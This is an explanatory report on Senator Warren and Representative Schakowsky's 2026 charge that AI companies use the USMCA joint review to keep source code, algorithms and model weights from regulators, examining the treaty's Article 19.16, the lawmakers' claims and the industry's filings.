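# Senator Warren's charge that AI companies use trade deals to escape oversight

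## The North American trade pact and its review

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is the free trade pact that has governed most commerce among the three countries since 1 July 2020, when it replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. Canadians call it CUSMA and Mexicans call it T-MEC. *USMCA Review 2026*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the pact covers a market of more than 500 million people and that trade among its members came to about $1.93 trillion in 2024. Most of the pact concerns goods such as cars, crops and manufactured products. One of its 34 chapters deals with digital trade, and a few lines in that chapter have become part of the argument over how governments should oversee artificial intelligence.

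On 22 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, both Democrats, wrote to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. In the letter (Office of Representative Jan Schakowsky, 2026), they allege that technology lobbyists are using a scheduled review of the North American trade pact to shield their companies from AI regulation. They want Greer to resist any expansion of the pact's protection for source code and algorithms, and to remove that protection from any revised agreement. Neither Greer's office nor the industry groups responded immediately, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). The groups had taken the opposite side well before the letter. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, told the government that forced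 disclosure of source code, algorithms and model weights threatens the sale of AI services across borders.

### What a trade agreement does, and who makes it

A trade agreement is a set of promises between governments. The oldest kind is a promise to lower or drop tariffs, the taxes a country charges on imports, for the other members. Newer agreements also contain promises about how each member will regulate at home, because a domestic rule can keep out a foreign product just as a tariff can. These promises apply to every member, so when American negotiators obtain a limit on what Mexican officials may demand of American software, the United States accepts the same limit toward software from Mexico and Canada.

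The member governments enforce the pact against one another. A member that thinks another has broken it can ask for a panel of independent trade experts, and no one can appeal the panel's ruling. A ruling does not always end the dispute. In December 2022 a panel ruled against the United States over how to count North American parts in cars, and the three countries had still not settled the dispute by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The panel procedure also generally covers the digital trade chapter.

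The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which Greer heads and which belongs to the Executive Office of the President, negotiates for the United States. Congress delegates part of USTR's power, since the Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce. For the USMCA, Congress used an arrangement called trade promotion authority, under which lawmakers set the objectives and required consultation, and in return agreed to vote on the finished deal without amending it. That authority expired in 2021, and no administration since has formally asked Congress to renew it.

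The three governments began talks in August 2017 and signed a text in November 2018. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives by the following year, and a Democratic working group won changes that the three governments adopted in December 2019. The signed version had guaranteed makers of biologic drugs, which come from living organisms, ten years of regulatory exclusivity. American law already gave them twelve, so the promise would have required no new law. Some lawmakers still objected because it could have made it harder for a later Congress to bring drug prices down, and the negotiators removed it. Warren and Schakowsky make a similar complaint about source code, that a promise to foreign governments can settle a question legislators at home are still debating.

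### The digital trade chapter

NAFTA's negotiators finished before most people had used the internet, and the agreement did not mention it. The USMCA was the first comprehensive US trade agreement to take effect with extensive digital rules. Its negotiators built on a template American officials had drafted for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country pact from which President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

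The result is Chapter 19, which the US government publishes as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade*. It applies to government measures that affect trade by electronic means. Government procurement falls outside it, so an agency that buys software for its own use can insist on seeing the code without breaching the chapter. Apart from the rule on source code, these are the main prohibitions:

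| Article | What no member may do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | Charge customs duties on digital products sent electronically from another member | Internal taxes, if they are consistent with the rest of the pact |
| 19.4 | Treat another member's digital products less favorably than comparable ones | Subsidies and grants |
| 19.11 | Restrict a business's transfers of information across borders | Restrictions necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, if they are not disguised barriers to trade |
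| 19.12 | Make a company keep its servers in the country as a condition of doing business there | Nothing |
| 19.17 | Hold an online platform liable as if it had written what its users post | Intellectual property law and the enforcement of criminal law |

General exceptions elsewhere in the pact, such as one for measures necessary to protect public morals, apply as well. The chapter also requires each member to keep laws against online fraud and to protect personal information. The cybersecurity commitment is much weaker, since members promise only to "endeavor" to do various things.

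American support for rules of this kind has wavered. In 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting some provisions on data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said the country needed room to decide how to regulate data and the technology sector.

Article 19.16 bars each government from demanding the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for letting the software into its market. A regulator or court that guards against leaks may still obtain either one when it has a specific proceeding under way, such as an investigation, an inspection, an examination, an enforcement action or a court case.

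### Source code, algorithms and model weights

The negotiators defined an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result." They did not define source code or mention model weights. Even a very small AI system shows how the three differ.

Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications. Its programmers write instructions in a language such as Python. The program takes three numbers from each form: years of experience, a test mark out of ten, and months out of work. It multiplies each by a set number, adds the results and invites the applicant if the total reaches 3. The written instructions are the source code. The algorithm is the procedure they express (multiply, add, compare with 3), and it would stay the same if someone rewrote it in another programming language or in plain English.

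The programmers write a second procedure, for training, to set the three multipliers instead of choosing them themselves. It starts with arbitrary multipliers and uses them to predict the outcome of several thousand past applications. It compares each prediction with what the company's managers decided, and after each mistake it adjusts the multipliers slightly. Suppose they settle at 0.5 for each year of experience, 0.3 for each test mark and minus 0.4 for each month out of work. These numbers are the model weights. An applicant with four years of experience and a test mark of 8 scores 2.0 plus 2.4, or 4.4, and gets an invitation. After six months at home with a baby, the same applicant would lose 2.4 points, score 2.0 and get no reply.

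An outsider who reads the source code can see what information the system uses, how the programmers trained it, and any rule that somebody wrote in by hand, such as a line rejecting everyone from one postal code. The code doesn't show whether time out of work helps or hurts an applicant. That is in the weights, where each month out of work counts for minus 0.4, so a six-month gap lowers the score as much as losing eight marks on the test. But the weights are three unlabeled numbers, and the outsider needs the code to know which is which. To find out why the system penalizes gaps, the outsider would have to look at the managers' old decisions. Someone who has both the code and the weights can run the system on any invented applicant, and can also set up a copy of it.

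The model behind a large system such as a chatbot can have many billions of weights. Few if any correspond to a single recognizable factor, such as a month out of work, so a person learns almost nothing by reading them. Investigators learn more by running the model and studying what it does, and they can do some of that as ordinary users, without the code or the weights. The source code may be fairly short and similar to what competitors use. Most of what distinguishes the product, and most of what a thief would want, is in the weights. Warren and Schakowsky describe weights as "core parameters that dictate an AI system's behavior," which is a fair short description, although programmers also add filters and instructions that affect what users see.

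### How the joint review works

The pact has an end date because the first Trump administration wanted a decision after five years on whether to continue it. Canada and Mexico objected that this would make investors nervous, and the three governments settled on a term of 16 years, to 1 July 2036, with a joint review after six. No earlier US free trade agreement had such a clause.

The 2020 law that put the pact into effect requires USTR to invite public comments at least 270 days before a joint review and to hold a public hearing. At least 180 days before a six-year review, USTR must report to the congressional trade committees on how the pact is working, what changes it will propose and whether it favors an extension. The president must also consult the committees. For the first review, USTR published its notice on 17 September 2025 and held hearings from 3 to 5 December, according to the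 Congressional Research Service's January 2026 study *USMCA Joint Review*.

The review rules for all three countries are in Article 34.7, published in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023). On the pact's sixth anniversary, the three trade ministers meet as the Free Trade Commission, which oversees the pact. A government that wants the others to act may send recommendations at least a month before the meeting. Each country's head of government must then confirm in writing if the country wishes to extend the pact. The ministers at the meeting of 1 July 2026 were Greer, Dominic LeBlanc for Canada and Marcelo Ebrard for Mexico, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister LeBlanc following trilateral CUSMA joint review meeting* (2026).

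If all three leaders confirm the extension, the pact gains another 16 years and the next review comes within six years. If one does not, the pact remains in force until 2036, but the commission must hold a review every year. The leaders can end these yearly reviews at any time by confirming the extension in writing. The pact is now under yearly review because the United States declined to extend it in July 2026. The law firm White & Case points out in *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* that an extension would still require no formal renegotiation.

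Any member may also withdraw from the pact on six months' written notice, and the pact then continues between the other two. It is unsettled whether an American president could give that notice alone. The Senate Finance Committee argued in 2020 that the United States cannot leave a trade agreement that Congress has approved unless Congress consents.

An extension alone would not change the digital trade chapter. Changing the text requires an amendment, which all three governments must accept in writing and approve under their own legal procedures. The amendment enters into force 60 days after the last government notifies the others of its approval, unless they choose another date. If it required a change in American law, Congress would also have to pass a bill. The review matters here mainly as leverage, because a government that wants different terms can refuse to confirm the extension until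 the others agree. Greer told the two trade committees in December 2025 that "a rubberstamp of the Agreement is not in the national interest."

Greer could use that leverage to seek what the technology companies want. In principle, he could also use it to seek what Warren and Schakowsky want, but deleting Article 19.16 would likewise require Canada and Mexico to agree. Unless the pact is amended or the United States withdraws, the article binds the country until at least 2036.

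## What Warren and Schakowsky charged

In their letter of 22 July 2026, Warren and Schakowsky write that the North American pact already stops governments from demanding source code unless they have an investigation open. They add that lobbyists want to extend this secrecy to model weights, and that this would limit or even bar federal and state efforts to regulate AI. Representative Schakowsky's office (2026) published the letter with 17 footnotes that let readers trace most of this to its sources.

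### The claims about the treaty

The lawmakers make the existing rule sound somewhat stricter than it is. They write that members may not require source code "outside of open investigations." But the exception in Article 19.16 also covers other steps, such as inspections, which can normally begin without suspicion of wrongdoing. They also leave out that the article forbids governments from demanding code only when they make it a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

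Their claim about model weights comes from Public Citizen, a consumer organization that has analyzed trade agreements since 1991. Its *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* describes the comments that industry groups filed for the joint review. According to that paper, the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants to stop governments from requesting information on model weights "as a condition for market access." Warren and Schakowsky omit those last words, which makes the association seem to want a ban on all requests for information about weights. The omission matters less than it might, because a law requiring developers to submit a model for review before releasing it would set a condition for market access, and the two lawmakers most want to keep that kind of law possible.

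To support their claim that all this would constrain American regulators, Warren and Schakowsky rely on Rethink Trade, a program of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. They quote its reports from March and July 2023 and cite a magazine essay by its director, Lori Wallach. Both reports came out while companies were seeking similar rules in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a deal the Biden administration was negotiating with 13 other countries.

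Apart from one Congressional Research Service report, the footnotes about trade cite only Public Citizen, Wallach's group and an earlier letter from Warren. Public Citizen takes a side in this dispute, but its account of the lobbying fits the passage Reuters quoted from the association's submission. The legal conclusion, however, comes entirely from people who want the rule removed.

Much of the rest of the letter is about harm from AI. Warren and Schakowsky mention prices that companies set by surveilling their customers, managers who let software decide on promotions and layoffs, and chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. These are reasons to regulate AI, but the lawmakers do not name a case in which the pact hindered a government that wanted source code to deal with one of these harms.

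### The $100 million

According to the letter, Big Tech has "spent $100 million lobbying against AI regulation." The footnote cites a Forbes article from November 2025, "$150 Million AI Lobbying War Fuels the Fight Over Preemption." The figure probably refers to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the network was starting out with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to spend the money on campaign donations and digital advertisements for politicians friendly to AI. By late October it had announced raising $100 million, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

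If the figure does come from there, Warren and Schakowsky have described it wrongly, because they present money raised for elections, much of it for the 2026 midterms, as money already spent on lobbying. The industry may well have spent more than that on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) reports that spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, although that covers all lobbying on AI, not only lobbying against regulation. Neither figure shows how much anyone spent on the trade pact.

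The lawmakers' claim that the industry pushed for a ten-year ban on state AI rules is better supported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* described industry lobbyists "flooding the Hill" in 2025 to keep the ban in President Trump's tax bill. The companies mostly let their trade associations speak for them. The attempt failed, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that, according to Public Citizen, threatens dozens of state laws with Justice Department lawsuits.

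### The questions for Greer

Warren and Schakowsky asked Greer to remove the source code provisions from any revised pact and to answer six questions by 5 August. In three of them, they asked whether Greer or other officials had talked with technology executives or lobbyists about source code secrecy, changes to the digital trade chapter or the joint review, and if so who took part, when, and with what result. They also asked what language the administration has sought in order to protect the power of local, state and federal officials to regulate AI, and requested a commitment to sign no trade agreement that preempts that power.

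Warren and Schakowsky's remaining question, the most serious, is whether officials agreed, in writing or by "a mutual understanding," to secure secrecy provisions in return for donations to Trump's campaign, his inaugural fund, his presidential library or the new White House ballroom. They offer no evidence of such a bargain and do not say that anyone struck one.

Public Citizen (2025) counted at least $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors during the 2024 election cycle and part of 2025. Nearly three-quarters of it favored Republicans, and a large share came from Elon Musk. Companies and executives also gave tens of millions of dollars to the inauguration. Giving on that scale can buy access, so it is fair to ask whether it influenced the trade deals. But donors with business before the government want many things from it, and the totals do not connect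 any donation to a clause about source code.

USTR does not appear to have published an answer. Two members of Congress writing on their own account cannot compel one.

### How the charge changed in the retelling

Warren's office made the accusation more forcefully when it announced the letter the next day. Its press release, *Warren, Schakowsky Press Trump Admin on Whether Big Tech Lobbyists Are Scheming* (2026), states as fact that companies are trying to "preempt even the federal government" from regulating AI effectively. It also raises matters the letter leaves out, such as state laws on exporting sensitive personal data and the use of copyrighted material to train AI models.

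The pact leaves governments free to demand code in certain circumstances but does not itself require disclosure, although Reuters reported that it "only requires disclosure of AI model details during government investigations." Reuters also wrote that Warren wanted to strengthen requirements so that regulators could see key information without a formal probe. She and Schakowsky made a more modest request, to delete Article 19.16. Deleting it would not oblige a company to reveal anything until a legislature or regulator wrote a rule requiring disclosure.

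The Next Web, a technology news site, departed further from the letter's text. In *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Warren accuses companies of turning contested domestic questions into trade concessions through the non-discrimination clause in recent bilateral deals. The July letter is about source code and algorithms in the North American pact, and it neither contains the phrase about concessions nor discusses those clauses. Warren and Schakowsky do mention in passing that Trump is using tariffs to make foreign governments drop digital regulations, and they cite the work behind Public Citizen's *Map*, which covers hundreds of laws in more than 60 countries. The confusion is understandable, because Warren had made the argument about bilateral deals four months earlier in a different letter.

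### The case for looking before anyone is hurt

The critics' best argument is that a regulator who must wait for a specific investigation can act only after harm has occurred. Public Citizen makes this argument in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025), filed for the joint review, and adds that the regulator may need the code to find out whether there is anything to investigate.

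The hiring program that marks applicants down for months out of work shows the difficulty. Parents who took six months off get no reply and don't know why, so nobody complains and no agency opens a case. If every hiring program were audited before employers could use it, an auditor with access to the code and weights might find the penalty in an afternoon. But a government that required such an audit as a condition of sale, including access to the code, would be making the sort of demand that Article 19.16 restricts. Public Citizen does not address whether a routine audit could count as an "inspection" or "examination" and so escape the restriction.

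Public Citizen lists many kinds of software that it thinks someone should be able to check in advance. Faulty code in a medical device can kill. A phone's software can be designed to shorten its battery life, or it can pass a child's data to strangers. Volkswagen installed software in millions of cars to cheat on emissions tests, and Public Citizen argues that scrutiny of the source code could have prevented this. The group also notes that competition authorities may need code to investigate whether Google or Amazon favors its own products in search results, but this example helps its case less because the exception allows such investigations.

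Public Citizen compares the rule to letting drug companies sell medicines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Rangel and Wallach (2024), in *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code*, make the same comparison, imagining a treaty that stops health agencies from asking for a medicine's formula and test data before people take it. The comparison works well for timing but less well for test data, because regulators judge a medicine largely by trial results, and Article 19.16 does not mention test results.

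Rangel, Rethink Trade's research director, and Wallach go further. They argue that a 2019 United States proposal at the World Trade Organization defined algorithms so broadly that even a description of one would have been secret. That would matter because many proposed AI laws would require only a written assessment of what a company's system does and whom it might harm. Their organization was more careful about the North American pact, writing in *Economic Liberties Investigation Reveals Big Tech's Ploy* (American Economic Liberties Project, 2023) that the pact "appears to" rule out demands for descriptions as well.

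Companies reply that they need protection against governments that would hand their code to competitors. The critics answer that World Trade Organization rules already require members to protect confidential business information. Rangel and Wallach add that if China has ignored those rules for decades, it will not follow a new one either, so a new rule would mainly bind the countries that keep their word. They say Washington could protect American code in China by enforcing the trade-secret commitments China made in a 2020 agreement with the United States.

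This reply is incomplete because trade-secret rules mostly govern what officials may do with code once they have it, while Article 19.16 limits when they can demand it. A company that fears leaks would rather not hand over the code at all.

### "International preemption"

Rethink Trade calls the larger danger "international preemption." In American law, preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The group uses the word by analogy to describe a trade agreement that takes a choice away from legislators before they make it.

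Congress has passed no general law on AI or data privacy. The American Economic Liberties Project argued in March 2023 that American negotiators are therefore in effect making national policy when they promise other governments that they will not demand source code. Rethink Trade then compared the digital rules with dozens of bills and policy documents and reported direct conflicts. Its examples for source code were the civil rights provisions of the proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the tests that the Facial Recognition Act of 2022 would have required, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It later published a tracker of state measures, announced in the American Economic Liberties Project's *100+ U.S. State Bills Jeopardized by Big Tech-Supported “Digital Trade” Scheme*. The tracker lists policies that "could conflict" with such rules, which is a looser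 test than finding that they do.

A bad treaty is harder to repair than a bad statute because every member must consent to the change. Rangel and Wallach think this is especially risky for AI, and they point to how often negotiators have had to revise the exceptions to source code rules. The Trans-Pacific Partnership's rule exempted software for critical infrastructure. A 2019 agreement between Japan and the European Union added exceptions for competition remedies and the enforcement of intellectual property. The USMCA instead extended the protection to algorithms and relied on a single general exception for specific investigations and proceedings. By Rangel and Wallach's count, only 12 of 181 agreements with digital trade rules protect source code, and the USMCA is the only one of those 12 that the US Congress has approved.

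Wallach has also made the argument to Trump's supporters. In *The Digital Trade Trap*, published in Compact in March 2025, she wrote that it seemed "improbable" that Trump would choose to put a trade agreement's dictates above American sovereignty, and accused lobbyists of playing a cynical game with him.

### The treaty text that House Democrats proposed

In November 2025, 17 House Democrats sent USTR their own comments on the review. Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Maggie Goodlander of New Hampshire led the group, and Schakowsky signed. The letter (Representative Jayapal's office, 2025) is more specific than the one Schakowsky wrote with Warren eight months later. Of the critics' documents, it comes closest to a draft of the chapter they would accept.

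The members want the source code provision, Article 19.16, deleted rather than reworded. They call it redundant because World Trade Organization rules already protect trade secrets, and they argue that it undercuts right-to-repair laws and outside audits of AI systems. Six states had begun to adopt right-to-repair laws since 2020, requiring manufacturers to share the software tools that owners need to fix a tractor or a wheelchair. Audits of AI systems "generally require source code disclosure," the members write, without citing a source. The charge of redundancy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, because an article that only repeated existing rules could not block audits that those rules allow.

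The House members did propose text for two other parts of the chapter. They fear that the non-discrimination clause, Article 19.4, prohibits any rule that happens to affect large American companies most, such as a ban on platforms that favor their own products. Their version, based on the US agreement with South Korea, would forbid a government to treat a product worse because of where it comes from or with the "predominant intent" of protecting competing products. Under one footnote, a rule that treats domestic and foreign products alike would not violate the clause merely because its effects differ. Another footnote would exclude online platforms from the definition of a digital product.

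Their proposal on data would still generally bar governments from requiring local storage or computing equipment. But a government could make an exception for any legitimate public policy objective, provided it did not discriminate arbitrarily between member countries. It would not have to show that the measure was "necessary," as Article 19.11 now requires. The draft would also shift the burden of proof to the complaining country, because a panel would presume that a measure qualified. To explain these changes, the members of Congress write that governments had tried to use the World Trade Organization's general exceptions 48 times and had succeeded twice.

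### How Warren came to the July letter

Warren had been making a version of this argument for more than three years. At the event where Rethink Trade presented its preemption report in March 2023, she said that companies facing regulation send their lobbyists "to rig a trade deal." She said drug companies and banks had done this before, and technology companies were now trying it with digital trade deals. Schakowsky, speaking at the same event, warned against letting Big Tech take over the Indo-Pacific talks. Warren also said that companies want to keep AI code "in a black box," according to Roll Call's *Critics say big tech uses trade deals to avoid data privacy laws* (2023). In April she and six colleagues asked the Biden administration for digital trade rules that would "complement" efforts to regulate AI, according to her office's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big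 Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules* (2023).

That October the administration told the World Trade Organization that it no longer supported four of the digital rules proposed under Trump, including the one on source code. Warren and Schakowsky then led ten lawmakers in a letter thanking President Biden, which Senator Warren's office announced in *Warren, Schakowsky Lead 10 Lawmakers Commending Biden Administration* (2023). They wrote, in the text that Vote Smart keeps on file, that the rules in the North American pact "can be read as" giving companies new secrecy guarantees and "could also potentially forbid" governments from screening AI code for racial bias. By July 2026 they were writing more firmly that such protections make it "virtually impossible" to hold AI companies accountable, although the wording of Article 19.16 had not changed.

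When Trump returned to office, Warren turned to tariffs. In May 2025 she wrote to Greer and the secretaries of commerce and the Treasury that the administration seemed to be using its tariff talks to get rid of foreign laws that technology companies disliked, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. She cited the companies' gifts to Trump's inauguration, their chief executives' good seats at the ceremony and the tariff exemptions they had won, according to her office's *Warren Presses Trump Trade Officials’ Prioritizing Big Tech-Friendly Trade Deals* (2025). Reuters' *Democrat Warren raises concern that US tariff deals will favor Big Tech* (2025) reported that she also asked for details of the officials' dealings with technology executives. That December she and two other senators pressed Greer over secrecy in the review of the North American pact.

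Her next letter to Greer is dated 31 March 2026, and her office announced it the next day in *Warren Presses Trade Ambassador Greer on Trump Admin Special Favors* (2026). The letter cites a study of the bilateral deals, but its main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which users had used to make sexual images of real people, including children. Warren (2026) gives an estimate of 4.6 million images in eleven days, 65 percent of them sexually explicit. Regulators in Britain, Ireland, France and the European Union opened or widened investigations, and she pointed out that they did so under laws the administration had attacked as unfair to American companies. Grok is a strong example of why foreign online safety laws matter to Americans, but it has little to do with source code, since anyone could see what it was producing.

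Near the end of that letter, Warren asked Greer whether the digital provisions in existing trade agreements cover AI regulation. In July, she and Schakowsky wrote as though that question were settled.

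## What the technology industry asked for

In the autumn of 2025, technology associations submitted comments to USTR in two public proceedings. One was the review of the North American pact. The other was the worldwide proceeding that USTR holds each year for its National Trade Estimate report. USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* invited descriptions of foreign laws and practices that hold back American exports or investment.

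The two proceedings are easy to confuse because the same associations filed in both within a few days and raised many of the same complaints. But a complaint about an Indian law places no obligation on American regulators, whereas a new clause in the USMCA would bind the United States too. Warren and Schakowsky's charge therefore depends on what the associations wrote about the pact.

### The comments that Reuters quoted

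Reuters illustrated the lobbying with passages from two associations. Neither passage seems to come from the comments on the pact.

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) represents about 400 makers and suppliers of network equipment and services. Reuters lists Apple and Amazon Web Services among its members. On 30 October, TIA filed its *2026 NTE and Section 1377 Comments* (2025) on foreign trade barriers. It told USTR in the cover letter that pushing back against efforts by "China and others" to mandate the disclosure of source code was "more important than ever". TIA commented on the pact separately, four days later.

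The other passage is a complaint by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) about forced disclosure, which named "model weights and training data" alongside source code and algorithms. Reuters dates the complaint to October. CCIA (2025) announced on 30 October that it had sent USTR a list of 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries, and it did not file its comments on the pact until 2 November. Those comments do not contain the passage, so it almost certainly comes from the October filing on foreign barriers.

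Reuters was right that both groups had pressed USTR about disclosure. But the evidence that anyone wanted the North American pact to cover model weights comes from CCIA's November filing, which Reuters did not quote.

### CCIA's request on model weights

In that filing, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), CCIA asked USTR to negotiate an "Annex for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence," new treaty text that Canada and Mexico would have to accept. The three governments would promise to "refrain from mandating disclosure of AI model weights," and the promise would apply to disclosure demanded "as a condition for marketing an AI application." CCIA did not define weights or explain why it wanted this.

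It did not ask for a similar promise about training data, although it had complained about forced disclosure of that data a few days before. It wanted copyright law that lets developers train models on other people's work without liability.

CCIA's wording is narrower than the versions Public Citizen and the two lawmakers gave, which also covered information about the weights. Under CCIA's version, a government could still require a developer to report how many weights a model has or the results of its safety tests, as long as it did not demand the weights themselves.

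Article 19.16 has an exception for regulators that covers source code and algorithms, but CCIA's request on weights does not include one. The omission may mean little, since the request was a single line in a public comment and negotiators could add an exception later. CCIA could also argue that an agency investigating a chatbot already on sale is not setting a condition for marketing it. But the negotiators of Article 19.16 limited their ban in much the same way and still wrote an exception. If the three governments adopted CCIA's line as it stands, a regulator would have a less certain right to a model's weights than to its source code. The request also suggests that CCIA did not think Article 19.16 clearly protected weights already, though whether it does is a separate legal question.

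Another part of the annex could affect more laws. CCIA wanted any mandatory AI rules to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds of user base or compute power" that put particular suppliers at a disadvantage. Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models often set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, so a government that disliked another's AI law could argue that its threshold violated this provision.

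The annex would also have governments share the results of their research and testing and exchange advice on identifying risks, so CCIA wanted governments to have some role in AI.

It is unclear which companies wanted the clause on weights. Jonathan McHale, CCIA's vice president for digital trade, signed the comments, which do not attribute proposals to individual members. Google and Meta both develop large models and belong to CCIA, but membership does not show that either asked for the clause. The comments do not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. The other associations' filings on the pact contain no request about weights.

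### Keeping the rules, adding to them and enforcing them

CCIA did not want a general renegotiation. It warned that long negotiations could weaken the rules its members rely on, and it asked USTR to avoid changes to the digital trade chapter in particular. The AI annex was one of a few additions it suggested in case an opportunity arose. Its members had substantial business at stake. By CCIA's figures, American companies sold about $75 billion of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico in 2024, 18 percent more than in 2022.

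Others were just as cautious. The Telecommunications Industry Association wanted the chapter preserved "in its entirety" (*Comments of the Telecommunications Industry Association*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance urged Greer to reject any proposal to reopen or dilute it (*Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, 2025). The Consumer Technology Association (2025) offered new wording only in case the three governments decided to change the text anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a short notice that it had filed comments supporting a "strong, modern trade agreement," with no detail on digital rules (*U S Chamber of Commerce USMCA Submission*, 2025). In a different proceeding, on a federal program to promote AI exports, the Chamber complained that "forced algorithm disclosure" hinders American companies abroad (*AI Exports Program Comments*).

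Two more organizations wanted larger additions. TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives, proposed annexes on AI and cybersecurity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute that favors light regulation of technology, filed its *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* on 3 November, proposing a broader chapter.

These were their main requests on technology:

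| Organization | Keep | Add | Enforce or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | The digital trade chapter as it is | An AI annex with the clause on weights; protection for end-to-end encryption | Canada's online news and streaming laws; Mexico's cloud rules for financial companies |
| TIA | The whole digital trade chapter | Nothing on source code | Mexico's phone testing rules; Canada's digital services tax |
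| BSA | The ban on forced disclosure of code and algorithms; the security exception | Provisions on AI, quantum computing and export controls | No particular Canadian or Mexican law |
| TechNet | Protection for source code and algorithms | AI and cybersecurity annexes; a ban on size thresholds aimed at US companies | Mexico's limits on importing uncertified devices for testing |
| CTA | The ban on forced disclosure of code and algorithms | A ban on the same thresholds; a narrower exception for restrictions on data | Mexico's limits on importing uncertified devices for testing |
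| ITIF | Protection for source code and free movement of data | A chapter that also covers AI and security; less freedom for government purchasing | Mexico's promises on intellectual property |

Warren and Schakowsky describe lobbyists who want to strengthen source code secrecy. CCIA's annex fits that description, but the associations were mostly trying to keep the secrecy they already have. The associations and the two lawmakers would therefore disagree about Article 19.16 even if nobody had mentioned model weights.

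Some of the additions would limit AI regulation without addressing source code. TechNet wanted the three countries to commit to "forbearance from overly prescriptive regulation" and to avoid safety standards that differ between countries. CTA made similar requests and also suggested letting governments restrict data transfers only under a strict national security test, instead of for any legitimate public policy objective. The House Democrats who wrote to USTR the same month wanted to change the same article in the opposite direction.

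BSA described the existing rule as broader than it is. It wrote that the pact must "continue to prohibit" forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, or other trade secrets" as a condition of market access, but Article 19.16 covers only source code and algorithms. A developer would regard unpublished model weights as a trade secret, so a clause with BSA's wording would probably protect them without naming them. BSA may have worded this loosely, since it presented the clause as an existing rule to keep.

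The complaints about particular laws have little to do with oversight of AI. CCIA wanted Canada to repeal the Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay news organizations, and the Online Streaming Act, which makes streaming services fund Canadian programs. It estimated that the streaming law could cost American suppliers up to $7 billion by 2030. It also objected to Mexican rules that, it said, prevent a payments company that uses one American cloud provider from choosing another as its backup. Among other complaints about Mexico, TIA objected to a requirement to test mobile phones in Mexican laboratories even if laboratories elsewhere have already tested them.

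CCIA and TIA had good reason to list anything Canada and Mexico were doing wrong, but neither group reported that either country had demanded source code or model weights from an American company.

### The case for keeping code secret

If nobody in North America is asking for the code, the companies must want the rule mostly because of other countries. TIA gives the clearest example, from India. India's telecommunications department required companies to submit source code under a security testing scheme before they could sell network equipment. USTR objected through the American ambassador in January 2025, and in June India relaxed the requirement. Manufacturers now submit a summary of their own test results and declare that the code is free of specific vulnerabilities. They must also promise to hand over the code for testing if someone carries out an attack through their product.

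TIA was still unhappy because the original demand remained in the regulation, and companies had only the government's assurance that it would not enforce the demand. India also had not defined what counts as an attack. TIA argued that source code contains defensive mechanisms subject to American export controls, and that testing laboratories could leak the code to competitors or endanger users' security. It recommended that certified laboratories try to break into the product, within limits agreed beforehand, instead of reading its code.

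This is a reasonable worry, even though TIA does not report a leak. A company can't recover a secret once a rival has it, and a laboratory that collects code from many manufacturers is an attractive target for thieves. CCIA did not make this argument about model weights, but it is even stronger there because the weights are most of what a thief would want. A government that required every developer to deposit its weights would have to guard them at least as well as the developers do.

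The long chapter on China in TIA's filing gives no example of a demand for source code, even though China is supposed to be the main danger and TIA put it first in the sentence from the filing that Reuters quoted. The closest is a complaint that Chinese rules make companies disclose "enterprise standards," internal product specifications that often contain trade secrets. Most of the chapter concerns pressure on Chinese buyers to choose domestic equipment, vague security reviews and restrictions on moving data abroad. China may well demand source code in ways that the chapter does not document.

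More broadly, BSA and ITIF argue that other countries will follow Chinese rules if the United States stops promoting its own. BSA wrote that the Biden administration created "a strategic void for adversaries to fill" when it withdrew support for the digital rules in 2023. ITIF pointed to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that lets members cite security as grounds for requiring companies to keep data in the country. ITIF argued that such requirements favor Chinese companies because they are willing to meet foreign governments' demands for surveillance and censorship.

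That is a plausible account of competition over data rules, but it explains less about source code. Neither organization names a country that began demanding code because Washington had changed its position. CCIA counted the source code rule among the provisions that have "gained traction in subsequent agreements" and took this as a sign of growing consensus. Rangel and Wallach's count of such agreements suggests that any consensus on source code is still small.

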